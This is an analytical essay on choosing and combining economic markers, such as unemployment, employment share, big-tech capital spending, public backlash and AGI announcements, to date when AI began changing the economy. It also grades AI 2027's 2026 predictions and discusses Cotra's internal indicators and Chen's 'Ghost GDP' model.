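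| October 2009 | 10.0% | 22 months | Financial crisis |
| April to July 2020 | 14.8% | 2 months | Pandemic |

A threshold of 10% unemployment is a poor detector of recessions. It catches only three out of 12, and in 2009 unemployment reached 10% four months after the recession had ended. The threshold detects hardship better, since all three were terrible times to look for work. Every crossing has been a false alarm for technological change, and computers transformed office work over the same decades without ever pushing unemployment to 10%.

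Requiring three months in a row would exclude 2009 under the revised figures, but not under those first published. The bureau originally reported rates of 10.2%, 10.0% and 10.0% for the last three months of that year, and later revised them to 10.0%, 9.9% and 9.9%. A bet settled in January 2010 would therefore have paid the side that would lose under the revised figures.

The 18% limit in deBoer's bet would have produced no false alarms since 1948, not even in the worst month of the pandemic.

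The example rule for mass job disruption does better because it has two conditions. The first is that the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, averaged over 12 months, falls by five percentage points. After the financial crisis the share fell just short of that, dropping 4.8 points from 79.9% in 2007 to 75.1% in 2010. The pandemic would have met the condition, because the share averaged about 74.7% from April 2020 to March 2021, compared with 80.0% in 2019. But the second condition requires the occupations most exposed to AI to do much worse than the least exposed. In 2020 waiters and hotel cleaners lost their jobs while accountants and programmers, who are more exposed to AI, worked from home, so the pandemic would almost certainly not have met the full rule.

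### Early or certain

How strict a threshold should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let C be the cost of acting when nothing was going to happen, L the loss from failing to act when something was, and p the probability that it is happening. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is cheaper when

p > C / (C + L)

A city deciding whether to open a retraining centre would waste $2 million if it opened one needlessly, and lose $18 million if a wave of job losses came and it had none. It should open the centre once the probability of such a wave passes 2/(2 + 18), or 10%. A student near the end of a long professional training would lose $300,000 in future earnings by leaving needlessly, and $100,000 by staying if AI is about to shrink the profession. She should leave only if the probability that AI is about to shrink it passes 300/(300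 + 100), or 75%.

Anyone using a marker this way needs to know how much a crossing should change the probability. The table compares a loose threshold with a strict one, assuming a 5% chance that a wave of job losses is starting. The figures in the first two rows are invented, and the rest follow from them.

| | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crossing if job losses are starting | 90% | 50% |
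| Chance of a crossing if they aren't | 10% | 0.5% |
| Probability of job losses after a crossing | 32% | 84% |
| Probability of job losses without a crossing | 0.6% | 2.6% |

The city and the student are equally rational about AI, but they should use different thresholds. The city should use the loose one, because 32% is well above its 10%, and the student should wait for the strict one.

The last row matters to anyone with a great deal to lose. Employ America's *Even If Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* points out that a rule designed to avoid all false alarms leaves some risk of recession even when its threshold hasn't been crossed. In the example, that risk is 2.6%. A government that would lose 50 times as much by failing to act as by acting needlessly should act once the risk reaches about 2% (1/51), before the strict threshold is met.

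AI caused none of the past crossings, so old data show roughly how often a threshold is crossed without it. Unemployment reached 10% in four of the 79 calendar years since 1948, or about 5%. No data exist on how often unemployment would cross the same threshold during a real wave of job losses from AI, so that entry in the table has to come from judgement.

The formula also treats the decision as all or nothing, but the city could rent a few classrooms before it builds anything, and the student could take an evening course in a second field. First steps like these have a small C, so they make sense at a much lower probability than the full commitment.

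## Combining markers and dating the onset from the record to the end of 2026

A threshold can pass every test on old data and still date only one kind of change. To turn several markers into a single date, people can:

- require all of them to cross their thresholds, so that the onset is the date of the last crossing;
- require a set number of crossings, such as three out of five;
- start with a probability that the change is under way, update it as each marker crosses or fails to cross, and date the onset from when the probability passes a chosen level.

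Suppose each of five markers has an 80% chance of crossing if AI is changing the economy and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the markers are independent, counting crossings gives these results:

| Crossings required | Chance of detecting a real change | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.001% |

Requiring all five markers would miss two out of three real changes. Requiring three out of five looks like an excellent compromise only because the example assumes the markers are independent. If all five always moved together, they would give no more information than one, and every version of the rule would have an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 10% chance of a false alarm.

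Counting also gives every marker the same weight, even though a large fall in employment is much stronger evidence of AI's effects than a remark by a company president. A probability estimate can give stronger evidence more weight.

### Updating a probability

Bayes' rule gives the size of each update:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a crossing if the change is happening ÷ chance of a crossing if it isn't)

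Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is replacing workers on a national scale, or odds of 1 to 9. She watches two markers, a rise in unemployment and a public backlash. Each has a 60% chance of crossing its threshold if AI is replacing workers and a 15% chance if it isn't, so each crossing multiplies the odds by four. After both cross, the odds are 16 to 9, a probability of 64%.

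This treats the two crossings as separate pieces of evidence, but a stock-market crash could cause both. Firms would cut jobs, and people who had lost work or savings would blame the AI companies, even if AI had replaced nobody. Suppose a crash has a 20% chance of happening whether or not AI is replacing workers, and that it changes each marker's chance of crossing as follows. (All these figures are invented.)

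| | If markets crash | If they don't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is replacing workers | 80% | 55% | 60% |
| AI isn't replacing workers | 55% | 5% | 15% |

Each marker's overall chance of crossing is the same as before. But the chance that both cross without AI replacing anyone is now 6.25% (0.2 × 0.55² + 0.8 × 0.05²) instead of 2.25% (0.15²). The chance that both cross if AI is replacing workers hardly changes, at 37% instead of 36%. The two crossings therefore multiply the odds that AI is replacing workers by about 6 instead of 16, and the probability rises only to 40%.

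The analyst can get a better estimate by checking whether markets have crashed. The probability is 19% if they have and 93% if they haven't, since the example contains little other than a crash or AI that would make both markers cross. A share index is therefore worth including even though a crash is weak evidence about AI itself.

Markers that stay below their thresholds count too. If neither of hers crosses, the probability falls from 10% to about 2%.

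All these numbers come from judgement, so two people can look at the same data and get different onset dates. That matters little to someone making her own decision, but two bettors would probably prefer to count crossings.

### Five rules and the dates they give

The following rules cover one marker each. The growth rule comes from Moll and MacAskill's bet.

- **Jobs:** both conditions for mass job disruption hold, namely a five-point fall in the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have a job and a ten-point shortfall in the occupations most exposed to AI.
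- **Growth:** US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year.
- **Markets:** capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle reaches 1% of US GDP in a calendar year.
- **Backlash:** at least 10% of Americans name AI, computers or technology as the country's most important problem in three consecutive Gallup surveys.
- **AGI declarations:** at the launch of a model, the chief executive or president of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind says that AGI has arrived.

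The table also shows what a different but defensible rule for the same marker would give.

| Marker | Crossed by early December 2026? | Alternative rule | Crossed under the alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | No | Young workers' employment falls behind in exposed occupations | Yes, 2022 or 2024 |
| Growth | No | Labour productivity growth leaves its normal range | Not by July 2026 |
| Markets | Yes, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $100 billion of annualised revenue | Yes, by July 2026 |
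| Backlash | No | More than half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI | Yes, summer 2023 |
| AGI declarations | Yes, 3 September 2026 | A company formally declares AGI | No |

The jobs rule was far from met. It needed more than six million people aged 25 to 54 out of work, but the whole labour force shrank by only about a million in the year to November, and unemployment fell. Employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October, the most since May 2024, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The backlash rule could not have been met either, because it needed three surveys and Gallup's figure was 1% in September, which left only October and November.

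The date of the onset then depends on how many crossings we require:

| Crossings required | Main rules | Alternative rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2025 | 2022 or 2023 |
| 2 | September 2026 | 2023 or 2024 |
| 3 | Not yet | July 2026 |
| 4 or 5 | Not yet | Not yet |

Switching to the alternative rules moves the two-crossing date by two or three years, and it decides whether a three-crossing date exists at all.

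September 2026 is a poor candidate for the onset. The two main rules behind it depend on how much the AI industry's biggest investors spend and what one of its leaders claims. Neither requires AI to have changed anything for people outside the industry. The two rules also aren't independent, because companies that need enormous investment have a reason to announce great progress. The rules that require a large effect on work or output give no date.

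Nobody stated these five rules in advance, which removes most of their value as evidence. The growth rule dates from August 2026 and the others from the end of that year, when the results were known. The 1% threshold for capital spending, for example, gives a date of 2025 because the five companies spent 0.8% of GDP in 2024 and about 1.3% in 2025. A threshold of 2% would have moved the date to 2026. Choosing between two rules for each of five markers gives 32 possible sets (2⁵), so anyone who favours a particular year can search for a set that produces it. The rules can fairly test only what happens from now on, and only if nobody adjusts them.

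### A prediction made in advance

The scenario *AI 2027* doesn't have this problem, because it came out in April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month, and its entry for late 2026 is titled "AI Takes Some Jobs". Several of its predictions for 2026 can be compared with the record.

| Prediction for 2026 | Record |
|---|---|
| "The stock market has gone up 30% in 2026" | By 4 December the S&P 500 was up 6.6% and the Nasdaq 4.1% |
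| "The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil" | Employment at ages 22–25 in the most exposed occupations was about 11% lower than in late 2022 |
| "a 10,000 person anti-AI protest in DC" | About 150 to 400 people at marches in San Francisco, and hundreds in London |
| OpenBrain has revenue of $35 billion | Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion in September |

The share-price prediction was wrong by a wide margin. Even at its highest point of the year, 7,844.52 according to finanzen.at's *Optimismus in New York* (2026), the S&P 500 was less than 15% above where it had started. After 4 December it would have needed to rise another 22% by New Year to reach a 30% gain for the year. The scenario also has AI companies leading the rise, but the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, gained 11.7%, nearly three times as much as the technology-heavy Nasdaq, according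 to La Nación.

The prediction of "turmoil" for junior engineers has no threshold, so it is hard to mark as right or wrong. The payroll data support its direction, although the exposed occupations include many besides programming. In the scenario, people who can manage teams of AIs are also "making a killing". Older workers in exposed occupations did gain jobs, but base salaries in those occupations hardly diverged from those elsewhere.

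Protests stayed small. Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco in March, in what the organiser, Michaël Trazzi, called the biggest AI safety protest in US history. He led about 400 in July, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). In November about 150 gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, although his movement had announced rallies in some 20 cities, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports London marches of more than 300 people in February and several hundred in November. Hundreds marched there again on 5 December, including opponents of local data centres, according to Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

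San Francisco's largest march was therefore 4% of the predicted size, but that November voters restricted data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. The scenario was arguably right that there would be a lot of hostility, though it was wrong about how people would show it.

Revenue is the only figure that came in above the scenario's prediction, although the comparison is not exact because one number is a total for the year and the other is annualised. One of the scenario's graders wrote in a discussion at Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the predictions and that the gap was growing. A bet on "an AI boom in 2026" would have won if it were settled on revenue but lost if it were settled on share prices.

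*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, puts progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If everything moved at that pace, the 20 months from April 2025 to December 2026 would take about 31 months (20 / 0.65), and the events predicted for late 2026 would arrive in late 2027. But the pace may change, and protests won't necessarily be delayed by the same proportion as benchmark results.

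*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, an independent count from April 2026, lists 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and only four as behind. It lists another 13 as "emerging", a label that could be applied generously, and nine as not yet testable.

A few wrong details don't discredit a scenario, because even the most likely one is unlikely to come true in full. If each of four independent predictions had a 60% chance of coming true, all four would do so only 13% of the time. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their scenario as roughly the most likely course of events, and say their median dates for AGI are somewhat later than the scenario's.

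### Whether public markers come too late

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the most important changes may begin out of public view. AI companies choose when to publish their models' test scores, usually at a launch, so a company could have a much stronger model in private and be using it to build the next one. She worries that each generation could speed up work on its successor, and that this process could be well advanced before anyone outside has evidence of it. Public markers such as unemployment or GDP would then cross their thresholds too late to be a warning.

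Mogensen and Stockton, in *Beyond benchmarks*, summarise the indicators she would like companies to report:

- the share of changes to a company's code that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed;
- how much higher-level decision-making authority the company gives to AI in practice;
- the results of randomised trials that compare staff working with and without its AI tools;
- its best internal test scores, published on fixed dates, such as every three months.

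Company leaders often boast about how much of their code AI writes, but who reviews it matters just as much. Suppose engineers spend 60% of their time writing code and 40% checking it. If AI does all the writing instantly and people still do all the checking, the same staff can produce at most 2.5 times as much code (1 / 0.4), and that limit disappears only when AI does the checking too.

Trials are useful because people misjudge how much a tool helps them, but the results so far are mixed. METR's 2025 trial found that experienced developers were 19% slower with AI, as Sarma and colleagues recount. A later METR trial suggested a speedup, but its method had problems.

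In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues suggest two similar triggers for governments to reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far away: AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They advise against making the response automatic, since thresholds are hard to specify in advance and the right reaction depends on circumstances. Sahm's plan for automatic payments would have given an expensive false alarm in 2024, which supports their caution.

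They would let governments wait until effects on jobs are observed before supporting workers, but would have them prepare that support earlier. Expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislation and administration. If AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, a government that started preparing only when unemployment rose would be too late.

The public can't check any of these indicators. A company decides what counts as "mostly written by AI" or "substantially automated", and it may want to impress investors or avoid regulators. Sarma and colleagues add that no company wants to be the only one to disclose such figures, so they recommend common formats and perhaps an agreement among companies.

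One proposal is for a third party to collect the figures and publish only an industry average. Cotra doubts that this would keep each company's figure secret, because there are so few leading companies. If the published average for three companies is 50%, a company whose own figure is 20% can work out that the other two average 65%.

A government agency could instead collect the figures in confidence, as central banks do with financial data. Cotra is sceptical of this too. Researchers are still learning which indicators matter, and she thinks they need open scientific discussion to work that out. A small agency might interpret the evidence too slowly, and the public might not believe its warning. She compares this arrangement to a pandemic in which only governments could see the infection figures.

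She argues persuasively for publication, but she doesn't give companies a reason to agree to it. Until they do, internal indicators are more useful to a regulator who can demand them than to a bettor. The indicators can also show only that the onset may be close, not when it happens.

### When GDP and profits look healthy

Public markers could also be misleading. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) describes how output and profits could grow while many households became poorer. Firms replace staff with AI, so workers earn and spend less. Other firms then lose sales and replace more of their own staff to protect their margins. Chen calls the gap between growth in output and growth in workers' income "Ghost GDP".

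In February 2026 the analysis firm Citrini Research published a fictional account of June 2028, in which American unemployment was 10.2% and GDP was growing strongly. Gizmodo's *An AI Thought Experiment on Substack Is Sending The Stock Market Spiraling* describes how the account frightened investors. A story about job losses moved share prices, which is another way a market marker can give a false alarm.

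In Chen's model, consumer spending is

C = [c × s + (1 − c) × (1 − s)] × Y

where Y is output, s is workers' share of income and c is the fraction of their income that they spend. Owners of capital spend only the fraction 1 − c of theirs. Chen sets c at 0.85 and s at 0.56, so consumers buy 54% of output. If AI raises output by 10% but cuts workers' share to 0.46, consumer spending falls by about 4%. Someone watching GDP would see a boom, and shopkeepers would see a slump.

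The result depends heavily on how little owners spend. The equation fixes the fraction they spend at 15%, because the two fractions must add up to one. Chen acknowledges that this is below the usual estimates of 30% to 40% and makes the test more severe. At 35%, the same change would raise consumer spending by about 1%. At 15%, investment, government spending and net exports would together have to grow by about 27% to absorb the extra output if GDP is to rise by the full 10%. A data-centre boom could supply some of that growth for a while.

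The danger is greater because the top fifth of earners account for between 47% and 65% of American consumer spending and often do office work that AI can do. A 10% fall in their incomes could reduce total consumption by about as much as the financial crisis of 2007–09 did. Many also have large mortgages. Chen calculates that a borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, which rises to 18% if their income falls by a fifth.

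As a stress test, Chen ran 2,000 simulations with different assumptions. In the median simulation, new kinds of work absorbed the displaced workers. About 14% of the simulations produced a severe crisis, but that share depends on the range of assumptions used, so it isn't a forecast of how likely a crisis is.

Chen lists eleven warning signs:

1. unemployment rises or wages stagnate in office jobs exposed to AI;
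2. software companies that charge per user lose revenue;
3. employers demand higher qualifications for exposed jobs whose tasks haven't changed;
4. spending falls mainly among people with high incomes;
5. more software companies default on private loans;
6. money changes hands less often while GDP grows;
7. AI's abilities improve faster than the economy can create new work;
8. prices in exposed industries fall by less than wages do;
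9. new jobs that complement AI appear too slowly;
10. card companies' fees shrink as AI agents choose cheaper ways to pay;
11. borrowers with excellent credit records miss mortgage payments in technology cities.

The list is more useful than most because each sign comes with a result that would count against it. The first sign fails if pay grows faster or unemployment is lower in exposed occupations than in others through 2028. The evidence so far leans towards that result. Unemployment has risen slightly less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, and advertised pay has risen more. Chen finds slower wage growth in exposed occupations between 2019 and 2023, but their wages were already falling behind between 2015 and 2019, and the additional slowdown isn't statistically significant.

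The sixth sign, a fall in how often money changes hands, would be a bad marker because that rate fell by 36% between 1997 and 2025, mostly before AI could have had any effect, and it also falls when a central bank creates money. Spending by high earners and late payments on good mortgages are better choices, because they would show a loss of income that might not appear in GDP. Neither would show that AI was the cause, so a rule that used them would still need the comparison between exposed and other occupations.
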